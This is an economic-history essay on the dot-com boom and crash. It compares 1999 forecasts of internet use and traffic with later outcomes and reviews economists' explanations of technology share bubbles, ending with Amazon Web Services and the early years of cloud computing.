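Amazon's shares fell from a closing high of $107 in December 1999 to less than $6 in the autumn of 2001, and returned to the old high in October 2009. Someone who bought in October 1999 and held until the end of 2010 earned about 9% a year, a decent result for a company whose sales and margins had disappointed. The return was that high because investors in 2010 were paying about 70 times Amazon's profit. It therefore depended on a new forecast, which turned out to be too low.

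Kay (2000), a British economist, mocked this style of valuation in *Stretching the figures*, published in April. He invented C.com, a company in a market with yearly sales of $500 trillion by 2010. With 5% of the market and a 1% margin, it would earn $250 billion. At 5% growth and a 10% discount rate, it would be worth $5 trillion in 2010, ten times as much as Microsoft, or $1.9 trillion when discounted back to 2000. Each ratio sounds modest, but the market is absurdly large, at about fifteen times world output in 2000. Kay also objected that profits are hard to earn in competitive businesses, and he was right about Amazon's first decade.

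### Industry forecasts and official counts

Research firms sold forecasts that supported investors' optimism. Forrester Research forecast that online retail sales in the United States would rise from $20.2 billion in 1999 to $184 billion in 2004, according to InternetNews' *Study: Online Retail to Reach $184 Billion by 2004*. *Israel's GartnerGroup Announces Its Internet Forecast* (Run, 1999) reported that GartnerGroup, a rival firm, presented a longer list of forecasts at a conference in Tel Aviv in spring 1999.

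| Forecast made in 1999 | Official figure for about that date | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| $184 billion of US online retail sales in 2004 | $71 billion | $196 billion in 2011 |
| 25% of consumer spending online in 2006 | 2.7% of US retail sales in early 2006 | nearly 18% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 70% of trade between businesses online in 2006 | 27% of US manufacturers' shipments in 2005 | 46% in 2010 |
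| $20 billion of sales to households in 2001 | $33 billion of US retail sales | $1.2 trillion in 2025 |

Forrester's forecast of $184 billion in online sales in 2004 required growth of about 56% a year. Sales grew 26% a year from 2000 to 2004, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*, and reached 2.0% of all retail sales. They did not pass $184 billion until 2011. Part of the gap arises because Forrester evidently counted more kinds of sale. The Census Bureau leaves out travel bookings and event tickets, and its figure for the last quarter of 1999, the busiest of the year, is only $5.2 billion. If Forrester's count was a third larger than the Census Bureau's, the comparable figure for 2004 is about $95 billion, or half the forecast.

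Inflation makes the forecast of $184 billion in online sales for 2004 look slightly more accurate than it was. That amount would have been 5.3% of all retail sales that year, a share online sales did not reach until about 2012.

Trade between businesses is harder to compare with Gartner's figure, because most of the electronic trade the Census Bureau counts did not use the internet in the sense Gartner meant. Large companies had exchanged orders and invoices over private networks, known as electronic data interchange, since long before the web. In 2004 these networks carried 85% of merchant wholesalers' electronic sales. Even with them included, electronic trade was 20% of the total for manufacturers and wholesalers that year. Census Bureau figures put the manufacturers' share at 26.7% in 2005 and 46.4% in 2010. The wholesalers' share in 2010 was 24.6%. Together the two came to about 35%,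 half of Gartner's figure for 2006.

Gartner's one near-term forecast was too low. It expected businesses to sell $20 billion to households online in 2001, but American online retailers alone sold $33 billion. Its errors were larger for later years, and almost all of an internet company's value in 2000 depended on profits expected many years later. Gartner also expected fewer than 15% of online merchants to be profitable in 2002, so anyone who bought dot-com shares because of its forecasts of use had to ignore its forecast of profit.

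### The traffic that didn't double every 100 days

Telecommunications companies made a much more expensive mistake about internet traffic. A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Odlyzko was at AT&T Labs during the boom and had been measuring the internet. In a 2010 message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko traced the figure to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. Odlyzko explained a few days later that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Other people repeated the number as if it described traffic on the whole internet.

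Internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public, but after that it roughly doubled once a year. Odlyzko, *Internet growth*, a paper from around the end of the boom, uses simple arithmetic to refute the claim that the faster rate continued. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that by about 17 million. Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would be 1.5 million bits per second for each of them, day and night. Most people had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

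The actual increase over those six years was between 1,200-fold and 2,100-fold. Among other estimates, the consultancy RHK put growth at about 200% a year, and CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, put it at a doubling every 12 to 18 months in the later 1990s. Not all of these estimates were independent of Odlyzko's, but none came near the popular figure.

In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network operator Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not keep up. Odlyzko's data suggested otherwise. On the link between Swiss universities and the United States, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic increased about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold.

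### The unused fibre and its later owners

By most estimates of the time, less than 5% of America's long-distance fibre was in use when the boom ended. That figure overstates how far companies had overbuilt, because digging the trench is the main expense and it makes sense to bury many more strands than are needed at first. Engineers had also learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground. Investors had paid prices that assumed capacity would be scarce, just as this technology was making it plentiful.

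Lenders and shareholders lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a controlling 61.5% stake for $250 million. WorldCom, UUNET's parent, went bankrupt in July 2002. Level 3 survived, but its shares fell from more than $100 to less than $5.

Demand for the fibre did arrive, but too late for the people who had paid for it, and the next owners got it cheaply. American universities leased idle strands for a research network from 2003. Google was buying strands by 2005, the year YouTube started, and cheap long-distance capacity helped make free online video affordable to provide. Level 3 bought several of its failed or struggling rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. Its successor, Lumen, signed about $8.5 billion of contracts in 2024 to connect data centres for Microsoft and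 other AI companies, partly along routes that date from the boom.

### Internet use while prices fell

Internet use kept growing after internet share prices fell in 2000, so the prices were a poor guide to how the internet spread from year to year.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite index, end of year | 2,471 | 1,950 | 1,336 | 2,003 | 2,175 |
| US online retail sales | $27.2 billion | $33.5 billion | $43.5 billion | $55.7 billion | $70.3 billion |
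| American adults online | 52% | 55% | 59% | 61% | 63% |
| Internet users worldwide | 410 million | 500 million | 660 million | 780 million | 910 million |

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the American exchange where most technology companies listed, lost almost half its value between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002. Over the same two years, the number of internet users worldwide rose by about 60%. Home broadband spread faster still, from about 3% of American adults in 2000 to about a quarter in 2004 and half in 2007.

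Two of these series did slow down. The share of American adults online rose by about three points a year, more slowly than in the late 1990s, but growth along an S-curve slows anyway once half the population has joined. Online retail sales are more informative because the Census Bureau measures them every quarter. Their year-on-year growth fell from 42% in the first quarter of 2001 to 11% in the third, when the country was in recession and the September 11 attacks took place. A year later growth was back to 38%, although share prices were close to their lowest point.

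Online sales shrank once, by about 6% in the year to the first quarter of 2009, as American households cut their spending generally in the financial crisis. Internet companies had not had a new crash of their own. The fastest growth in online sales since 2000 came in the second quarter of 2020, when lockdowns pushed them 54% above their level a year earlier. Shoppers seem to have responded to their incomes and to closed shops, and hardly at all to the price of internet shares.

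Online shopping was 0.2% of American retail sales in 1998, according to ITIF's *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022). The pandemic caused the jump from 10.5% to 14.6%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026) reports seasonally adjusted online sales of $347.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about twelve times the total for the whole of 2000. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the online share of retail sales at nearly 18%. More than nine in ten American adults use the internet. Worldwide, about 6 billion people used it in 2025, close to three-quarters of the population.

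### Losses, recoveries and the giants of 2000

According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), an index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. Those figures would leave investors from 1997 with twice their money, though most people had not bought then. In Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* (2003), the gain was more than 1,000% and had vanished completely by the end of 2000. The two studies probably weighted the companies differently.

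The Nasdaq Composite stood at 1,005 the day Netscape, which made an early web browser, went public in August 1995. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen 77%, a loss of $4.4 trillion. It didn't close above its old record until April 2015, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies, took until late 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years* (2025). Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that, after inflation, the Composite recovered only in January 2018. Ten-year US government bonds bought in March 2000 yielded about 6% a year.

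Cisco, which made the equipment that directs traffic across the internet, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its market value passed $500 billion in March 2000, nearly 190 times its yearly profit (Fortune, 2026). For investors at that price to earn 10% a year for ten years, with the shares then trading at 20 times earnings, Cisco needed a profit of about $65 billion in 2010, ignoring share buybacks, but it earned $7.8 billion. Its sales, which had been growing by about 35% a year, shrank in both 2002 and 2003, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*, and the shares lost almost 90% of their value.

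Unlike eToys, Cisco doubled its sales in the decade after the peak and remained the leader in its market, and the internet ran on its machines. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the technology and the company but still lost money, because they paid about eight times too much. Cisco's shares passed their 2000 closing record of $80.06 in December 2025, but they would have needed to reach about $150 to match it after inflation. Fortune reports a new high of $119.36 in May 2026.

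Most of the other largest companies of the time also did poorly. Tully (2024), in *As Apollo's chief economist declares the Nvidia-inflated AI bubble*, tracked the ten most valuable American companies of December 2000 until February 2024, counting dividends. Eight of them returned less than the S&P 500 index of large companies, which gained 500%. General Electric, the largest, returned nothing, the bank Citigroup lost 80% and the insurer AIG lost 94%. Microsoft rose 29-fold and Walmart 11-fold, which lifted the group's return to about 7% a year, one percentage point below the index. Only Cisco, Microsoft and Intel were technology companies, so the results reflect how very large companies fared in general as much as the effect of the internet. The comparison also starts nine months after the peak, when Cisco's share price had already halved.

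### Direction, size, timing and winners

Nearly all investors in 2000 expected internet use to grow, and they were right, as investors had been about the spread of railways and radio.

Internet share prices in 2000 implied the wrong revenue for the sector over any period that could justify those prices, and were even further off on profit. Over 25 years, though, online retail grew far beyond the $184 billion that Forrester had forecast, and Amazon far beyond McKinsey's best case. If Amazon had sold $85 billion in 2010 and then grown by 12% a year, the rate McKinsey used for the years after 2010, its sales in 2024 would have been about $415 billion, two-thirds of the actual figure.

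By a rough estimate, the delay in profits alone could account for more than half of the dot-com crash, even if every company had eventually earned what investors hoped. A seven-year delay, like the one in Forrester's forecast, cuts the value of a distant profit by almost half at a 10% discount rate and by nearly two-thirds at 16%, while the dot-com index fell by 80%. Lower profits, failed companies and any rise in the return that investors required have to explain the rest.

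Investors were worst at predicting which companies would win. At $86 a share, eToys, an online toy shop, was worth $7.7 billion, about a third more than Toys "R" Us, although the older chain took in as much in a day as eToys did in a year. eToys closed in March 2001 with its shares at nine cents. Toys "R" Us went bankrupt in 2017, partly because customers had moved online, so eToys' investors had been right that people would buy toys online but wrong about which company would sell them. Forrester had expected established store chains to win online retail, but Amazon came first, with Walmart a strong second.

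Investors were also right about online advertising but picked the wrong company. In February 2000 they valued Yahoo at three times as much per customer as Amazon, because they expected online advertising to be less competitive than retail. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that advertising was the better business. But the big winners were Google, which did not list its shares until 2004, and Facebook, which did not exist in 2000.

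Such concentration was already known, as Desmet and colleagues had cited Morgan Stanley research on 1,243 listed technology companies in which 5% of the companies produced more than 86% of the value created. In theory, an investor could have dealt with this by buying shares in every company. The internet companies in Ofek and Richardson's later sample were worth about $1.2 trillion together at the end of February 2000, of which Amazon made up about $24 billion. By the end of 2024 Amazon's share price had risen about 64-fold, so the same Amazon shares were worth about $1.5 trillion, more than the entire sector had cost. Counting only those shares, a buyer of the whole sector would have earned less than 1% a year over almost 25 years.

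## Explanations of the dot-com boom and crash

The Nasdaq Composite more than quadrupled between August 1996 and March 2000, and by October 2002 it had lost the entire gain. Economists still disagree about why. If investors in March 2000 were making their best guess from poor information, the price of an internet share was a forecast that turned out to be wrong. If pessimists could not sell, or if buyers were paying for a fashionable name, the price is much weaker evidence of what informed people expected.

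### Uncertainty about growth

A share can be worth more when investors are less sure how fast the company will grow, even if they expect the same growth on average. Take a company whose payouts will grow at a constant rate for ever. The present-value formula then shortens to:

P ÷ D = 1 ÷ (r − g)

Here D is next year's payout and g is its yearly growth rate. At a discount rate of 10%, certain growth of 5% makes the share worth 20 times next year's payout. If growth will instead be either 2% or 8%, with equal chances, the share is worth 12.5 times the payout in the bad case and 50 times in the good one, or about 31 times on average. The good case adds more than the bad case takes away because the ratio is convex, meaning that it rises more and more steeply as growth approaches the discount rate. Anyone who worked back from the multiple of 31 while treating growth as certain would conclude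 that investors expected growth of 6.8% a year, when they expected 5% on average.

Ofek and Richardson claimed that internet companies needed implausible growth to justify their share prices. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004; final version 2006), Pástor and Veronesi argued against this claim that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. In one of their examples, investors require a return of 20% a year and pay 50 times next year's payout. That price requires payouts to grow 18% a year if growth is certain, but only 13% on average if growth could be anything within about seven percentage points of the average.

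In that example, growth above 18% has a one-in-seven chance but accounts for about 72% of the share's value. At the top growth rate, 19.99%, the share would be worth more than 7,000 times its payout.

Their full model is less extreme, because competitors arrive at a random date, 20 years ahead on average, and wipe out any unusual profits. It explains the ratio of market value to book value, which is the owners' capital as recorded in the accounts. For all Nasdaq companies together, this ratio was 8.55 on 10 March 2000. In one version, investors want shares in general to return three percentage points a year more than safe bonds, and expect Nasdaq companies to earn three points a year more on their capital than companies on the older exchanges. The ratio would have been 4.87 if investors had been certain of that advantage, and 7.41 if their uncertainty about it had a standard deviation of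 three points. A standard deviation of 3.38 points gives the actual 8.55.

The same amount of uncertainty also fits the volatility of share prices (the standard deviation of yearly returns). Without uncertainty, the model produces a volatility of about 25%. With 3.38 points of uncertainty, it produces 47%. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the year. Of 2,691 Nasdaq companies, two-thirds had share prices that the model could explain without uncertainty. The companies whose prices required the most uncertainty also tended to have the most volatile shares.

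This is good evidence that uncertainty was high, but weaker evidence that prices were right. A craze would also make prices high and volatile, and Pástor and Veronesi favoured combinations of assumptions that matched the actual volatility. They also assumed generous profits. At the end of 1999 Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% a year on their capital, against almost 19% for companies on the older exchanges, so investors would have had to expect Nasdaq companies to overtake the others and stay ahead for two decades.

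To justify its share price, Yahoo needed only about a 1-in-152 chance of matching Microsoft's profitability over the previous 12 years, and those odds seem reasonable. Amazon needed annual profitability about ten percentage points higher than that of companies on the older exchanges, although in 1999 it had lost $1.26 for every dollar of its owners' capital.

In the model, share prices crashed because profits fell. Nasdaq companies earned 9% on their capital in 1999, then lost 3% in 2000 and about 20% in 2001. Investors knew so little about long-run profitability that one bad year changed their expectations a lot. In the version above, the results for 2000 alone cut the expected advantage in profitability over older companies from 3 percentage points to 0.9. Pástor and Veronesi estimate that uncertainty did not fall at first. It was about as high at the end of 2000 as a year earlier, and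 higher at the end of 2001.

Bond prices can help distinguish uncertainty from optimism. A bondholder gets back at most what the company owes him, so he loses from a greater chance of failure but gains nothing from a greater chance of huge success. Uncertainty should therefore raise a company's share price and lower the price of its bonds, whereas optimism should raise both.

In *Uncertainty and Valuations*, Cremers and Yan (2016) used data on American companies from 1994 to 2006 to test whether uncertainty raises share valuations and lowers bond prices, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. They first measured uncertainty by a company's age, as Pástor and Veronesi had done in earlier work. Young companies had higher share valuations, but they also tended to have higher bond prices. None of the eight measures that Cremers and Yan tried gave the predicted result consistently for both shares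 and bonds. In a published comment, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) rejected the bond test but agreed that economists need to think harder about measuring uncertainty. The bonds in the study also came almost entirely from companies with good credit ratings, which few dot-coms had, so the test provides little direct evidence about internet shares.

If uncertainty did drive prices, a share price is a forecast of the average outcome, which a few huge successes can pull far above the most likely one. Under the beliefs that fit Amazon's price in March 2000, Amazon would more likely than not have less capital in 2014 than in 1999, but it had a 1% chance of having almost nine times as much.

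The explanation also implies that valuation ratios will fall as a technology's future becomes clearer, a point that Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) makes about AI. Share prices can still rise while these ratios fall. If a company's profit doubles while its price-earnings ratio falls from 40 to 25, its share price rises by 25%.

### Risk that grows with adoption

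A new technology can become riskier for investors as it succeeds. While only a few small companies use it, its failure hurts few people, and investors can offset the loss by holding many other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment makes everyone poorer at once. Holding many shares cannot remove this systematic risk, so investors require a higher return for bearing it.

Good news can then lower a share price. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $100 in ten years and require a return of 8% a year, so the payment is worth $46 today. Good news raises the expected payment to $120, but it also makes adoption across the economy so likely that investors require 12%. The payment is now worth only $39.

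In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, a few small companies try the new technology, everyone learns from their results, and the rest of the economy adopts it if it looks productive enough. They simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the technology in about 2% of them. In those histories, the new companies' ratio of market value to book value rose at first because profits were beating expectations, then fell as investors required a higher return. Investors in the model never expect a fall, and they earn a fair return on average over all 50,000 histories. The rise and fall appears only when someone picks out the histories that ended in adoption afterwards. People can also be better off after adoption even though their shares are worth less, because they expect higher incomes later.

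The internet data fit several of the model's predictions. Nasdaq's beta, the usual measure of systematic risk, doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. This means that when the older exchanges moved by 1%, Nasdaq moved by an average of 1% in 1997 and 2% in mid-2002. The volatility of Nasdaq and the older exchanges peaked in 2002, and American productivity growth sped up soon afterwards. Pástor and Veronesi concluded that large-scale adoption of the internet became certain in 2002. They found a similar pattern for American railways around 1857.

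But they dated adoption mostly from the share prices they were trying to explain. The share of American adults online rose by a few points in 2002, much as it did in the years before and after.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found a more basic problem. In one version of the model, the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. In the other, more realistic version, it can adopt whenever that seems worthwhile. With the standard settings, they found that share prices rise and then fall only when the date is fixed. When it is flexible, prices rise all the way to adoption.

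They explain the difference with an approximation that works well for both versions:

log price ≈ log price if adoption happened today + w × gap

The gap is the difference in log price between a technology that the economy will never adopt and one that it adopts today. It comes entirely from the higher return that investors require after adoption. The weight w is the fraction of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Good news raises expected profits, which raises the price, but it also brings adoption nearer, which reduces w and lowers the price. The price therefore falls only if news suddenly brings the expected adoption date much closer.

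A fixed adoption date produces that result. Suppose that the economy will either adopt the technology in year 8 or never adopt it, which in a model that ends in year 30 has the same effect as adopting it in year 30. If the chance of adoption is 20%, the expected date is year 25.6. If good news just before year 8 then raises the chance to 80%, the expected date jumps to year 12.4, and w drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With a flexible date, each piece of good news brings adoption a little closer from the start, so the required return rises gradually, and the improvement in expected profits always outweighs that rise.

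Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behave in much the same way. For the flexible version, however, they showed only the ratio of market value to book value, which rises and then falls. The ratio falls because the companies' capital grows faster than their market value, but the share price never drops. Gutierrez and Ready also tried 16 combinations of the most important settings with a flexible date, and the price did not fall in any of them. They could produce a fall only with settings they consider implausible, such as profits that return to normal extremely fast.

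If adoption risk had caused the dot-com crash, share prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising. Gutierrez and Ready found that, among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, analysts' profit forecasts and actual profits both dropped sharply as prices collapsed. This pattern fits an explanation based on uncertainty followed by bad news well, but not one based on adoption risk.

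Gutierrez and Ready ran the same check on companies held by five investment funds that specialise in AI. From October 2022 to December 2025, the companies' share prices and profitability rose together. Surveys already showed most firms adopting AI, so under the 2009 model good news should have begun to push prices down. The test is rough because, as Gutierrez and Ready admit, nobody can measure the probability of economy-wide adoption precisely. Systematic risk rises during adoption in both their version of the model and the 2009 version, but they dispute that this rise alone can cause a crash.

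According to the 2009 paper, a fall in technology shares can mean that investors have become more confident the technology will spread. But if Gutierrez and Ready are right, as seems more likely, a sharp fall usually reflects bad news about profits or a cause outside the technology.

### Limits on betting against shares

In both of those models, all investors hold the same beliefs. Real investors disagree, and pessimists have a harder time acting on their opinion than optimists do. An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it. One who thinks it is too expensive and doesn't own it has to sell short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and later buying one back to return to the lender. If few shares are available to borrow, the pessimists stay out and the optimists set the price.

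Ofek and Richardson looked for signs that internet shares were hard to borrow in February 2000. Short sellers had sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit, and the lender pays less interest on it when the shares are scarce. This interest rate averaged 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. The rates for 46% of internet companies were as low as those for the tenth of other companies whose shares were hardest to borrow.

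Option prices also suggest that internet shares were harder to sell short than others. A call is the right to buy a share at a set price, and a put is the right to sell one. Selling a call and buying a put with the same set price pays off like a short sale, so the prices of the two options imply a price for the share. If the share trades above that implied price, investors are presumably having trouble selling it short. Ofek and Richardson found this gap in 36% of pairs of options on internet shares and 24% of pairs on other shares.

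The optimists were mostly private investors. Institutions held 26% of the median internet company, compared with 40% of the median company in other sectors, and the largest pension funds held internet shares at about half the sector's weight in the market. On their first day of trading, internet shares with few very large trades rose by a median of 125%, while those with many rose by 27%.

Lock-ups made shares even scarcer. When a company lists, it usually sells only 15–20% of its shares to the public, and its founders, staff and early backers agree not to sell theirs for some months, typically six. The end date is public, so in an efficient market the price should change little that day. In the five days up to the end of a lock-up, internet shares fell 4.1% relative to an index of internet shares. Including the days around the expiry, they did about a third worse than the index over the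 following months, before the crash of March 2000. Insiders sold gradually, which may be why the fall took so long.

Ofek and Richardson explain the crash by the end of lock-ups, which had kept insiders from selling their shares. Almost $300 billion of internet shares came out of lock-up by the summer of 2000, many of them that spring. Insiders could then sell, but they needed buyers even more optimistic than the existing ones. The index fell from 1,030 to 430 between 1 March and 30 April.

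The timing fits, but the evidence that a scarcity of shares caused the boom has weakened. Ofek and Richardson had not studied whether investors could use options and futures to get around the limits on short selling. *Options and the Bubble* (Battalio and Schultz, 2006) used prices recorded during the trading day instead of at its close, and almost all the gaps between option and share prices disappeared. Pessimists could apparently have bet against most internet shares at close to the market price. Schultz (2008) then found that internet shares collapsed whether or not their lock-ups were about to end. The cost of borrowing shares, an extra percentage point a year, also seems too small to deter anyone who expected a share to lose 80% of its value, although investors may not have been able to borrow many shares at that rate.

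For a few companies, however, scarcity clearly distorted the price. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied 3Com, a network equipment maker that owned Palm, a maker of handheld computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to outside investors and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06. Each 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least $145 for its Palm shares alone, but it closed at $81.81. Investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with about $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion.

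The case of 3Com and Palm avoids the joint-hypothesis problem. Showing that their share prices were inconsistent takes no assumption about growth or the discount rate, since each 3Com share entitled its owner to a fixed number of Palm shares. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but hardly any Palm shares were available to borrow, and the gap took about two months to close. Lamont and Thaler found only six such cases, so mistakes this obvious were rare, but it is hard to believe that less obvious ones were also rare.

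Professional investors who could see the mistake didn't necessarily bet against it. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the shareholdings of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions and are free to sell short. In September 1999 the funds had 31% of their shareholdings in expensive technology shares, which made up only 21% of the market. They sold many of these shares before each one fell, so they seem to have been riding the boom on purpose. (The official filings leave out short positions, but the funds' returns also moved with technology shares.)

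Betting against the boom too early was risky. Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds, refused to buy technology shares and lost many of its clients. It announced its closure at the end of March 2000, three weeks after technology shares peaked.

These findings suggest checking a few things before treating a share price as a forecast. If only a small part of the company's shares trade, as at Palm, the buyers of those shares set the value of the whole company. A high fee for borrowing the shares, or a lock-up about to end, is a warning that the price leaves out the views of some of the best-informed sceptics. Heavy buying by professionals is less reassuring than it looks, because they may plan to sell before the price falls.

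Investors have more room to disagree when nobody knows much about future profits, so disagreement also connects this explanation with uncertainty. Pástor and Veronesi make this point about the unusually heavy trading in internet shares, but they argue that nobody has shown scarcity to be strong enough to account for the price of the Nasdaq as a whole.

### Stories and names

Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* appeared in March 2000, the month technology share prices peaked. In his account, rising prices make early buyers rich, newspapers and neighbours tell their stories, and the stories draw in more buyers, who push prices up again. Stories about a new era, such as the internet age, give people a reason to think that the old limits on valuation no longer apply. The process reverses when prices stop rising, so a crash can happen without any particular bad news.

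Shiller's main evidence was the price of American shares relative to their average profit over the previous ten years. In early 2000 this ratio was about 44, against a peak of 33 in 1929. The ratio was a good warning in 2000 but had been a poor one before. Using similar ratios, he and John Campbell estimated in a 1998 paper that American shares would lose about 40% of their value after inflation between 1997 and 2007, but they gained about 45%.

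Company name changes are a sharper test of whether a story can move a share price. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares returned an average of 74 percentage points more than expected, and the gain did not fade soon afterwards. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as those that worked online. Some increase might still have been justified, because a new name can signal a new strategy.

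Before the crash, companies' shares rose when they added the internet to their names, regardless of how much internet business they had. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) found that after the crash, the shares of companies that dropped the internet from their names gained about 64% over 60 days, again regardless of their internet business. Information about profits can't easily explain both results.

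Most of these companies were very small, and a few enthusiastic buyers can easily move a tiny company's share price. The study can't show that Cisco's shares were expensive for the same reason. Pástor and Veronesi accept the findings on names and on Palm as good examples of apparent irrationality, and argue only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the overall level of the Nasdaq.

Greenwood and Nagel (2009) provide better evidence about large sums of money by comparing managers of American mutual funds by age. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older ones, and they bought more after prices had risen. Investors who had never been through a crash were apparently quicker to assume that rising prices would keep rising.

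When stories drive prices, a rise shared by every company with a popular label is very weak evidence about any one of them. It is more informative to compare companies that share the label but differ in how much of their revenue comes from the technology. If investors pay the same premium for all of these companies, they are probably not forecasting revenue.

### High prices that pay for the technology

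A company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply and spend it on the technology. Some of the use that investors predicted then happens because their prediction raised the share price. In the accounts so far, share prices reflect investors' bets on events but do not affect those events.

Amazon, for example, borrowed €690 million from European investors in February 2000, through bonds that they could exchange for its shares. It was still losing money, and a few weeks later it would have struggled to get such terms. Amazon ended 2001 with about $1 billion in cash and securities, so without that loan it would have had much less money to keep it going until 2003, its first profitable year. Investors also paid for the fibre that later carried free online video, because they overestimated internet traffic.

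An example like this can't show how common the effect is, because companies with good prospects have high share prices and also invest a lot. Campello and Graham (2013), in *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?*, avoided this problem by studying companies outside technology in the late 1990s, whose shares rose with the boom although the internet had not improved their prospects by nearly as much. When their share prices rose beyond what their business justified, the companies that had difficulty raising money sold more new shares, invested more and saved more cash. Those with easy access to money did not. So high prices seem to matter mainly because they help companies that are short of cash, as most dot-coms were.

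*Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, by Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, models how limits on short selling can affect investment. In the model, these limits keep pessimists from selling, so disagreement among investors pushes the share price above fundamental value. Managers respond by issuing shares and investing the money. The paper measures disagreement by the spread of analysts' profit forecasts for each company. When disagreement rose, companies issued more shares and invested more, and their market value rose relative to the cost of their assets. Analysts may also disagree more about companies with promising new projects, which would produce some of the same pattern.

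American venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies, put in more than $100 billion in 2000 and only about $20 billion in 2002. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2007), in *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, studied business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to one such fund. Nearly half of the companies that started up were still in business in 2004, a survival rate at least as high as in other new industries. Receiving venture capital made no difference to a company's chance of survival.

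Goldfarb and colleagues think investors copied one another, believing that an internet company had to "get big fast" to win its market. Investors therefore gave too much money to a few companies, while small businesses that could have made a decent profit in a narrow market never started. High share prices may have sped up the spread of the internet through fibre and a few large sites, but slowed it elsewhere.

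High share prices help companies raise money for new capacity, which makes a service cheaper and increases its use. The added capacity also leaves companies competing for customers at low prices, as happened to the owners of America's long-distance fibre. This feedback makes a high share price a better forecast of use but a worse forecast of profit. A boom in a technology's shares is therefore some evidence that the technology will spread, even if the shares are overpriced, provided that companies are issuing shares or borrowing against them and spending the money on equipment. Sales between existing shareholders do not fund new capacity.

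## Cloud computing shares and cloud use from 2006 to 2022

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of buying machines and programs. Amazon funded the first large cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), from its online shop, so it did not need a share boom as the fibre networks of the 1990s had. AWS began renting out storage in March 2006 and servers that August. GeekWire's *AWS at 20* gives the early prices as 15 cents a month for a gigabyte of storage and 10 cents an hour for computing power. Jeff Barr, who promoted the service, remembers wondering at dinner whether the day's customers had brought in enough to pay for a steak.

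### Wall Street's view in 2006

In September 2006 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told a conference at MIT that web services would become a growing source of income, according to Hines (2006), in *Bezos Opens Web-Services Sharing for Profits*. Amazon's shares had lost about a fifth of their value in one day in July, when the company reported that profit had more than halved as its spending on technology rose, and they ended the year about 16% down. In November *BusinessWeek* put the new services on its cover as a risky bet, and Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Expands its Infrastructure Ambitions* (2006) described Wall Street as "confused and unimpressed". According to SiliconANGLE's *Ten years on, Jeff Bezos' 'risky bet' on Amazon Web Services* (2016), analysts complained that Amazon was entering what looked like an unrelated business when its shop was barely profitable. Amazon was also spending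 on several other projects, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in its shares AWS caused.

Amazon was worth about $10 billion in 2006, and AWS had more than $62 billion of revenue in 2021, according to CNBC (2022). AWS's operating profit in 2021 was $18.5 billion, or roughly $14.6 billion after tax. At 20 times earnings, AWS would have been worth about $290 billion in 2021, which is equivalent to about $70 billion in 2006 at a discount rate of 10%. A one-in-seven chance of this outcome would therefore have been worth as much as the whole of Amazon in 2006. This calculation leaves out the tens of billions of dollars that AWS had to spend on data centres in the meantime. Investors must have put the chance well below one in seven, if they considered it, which was not absurd for an online bookseller renting out servers by the hour.

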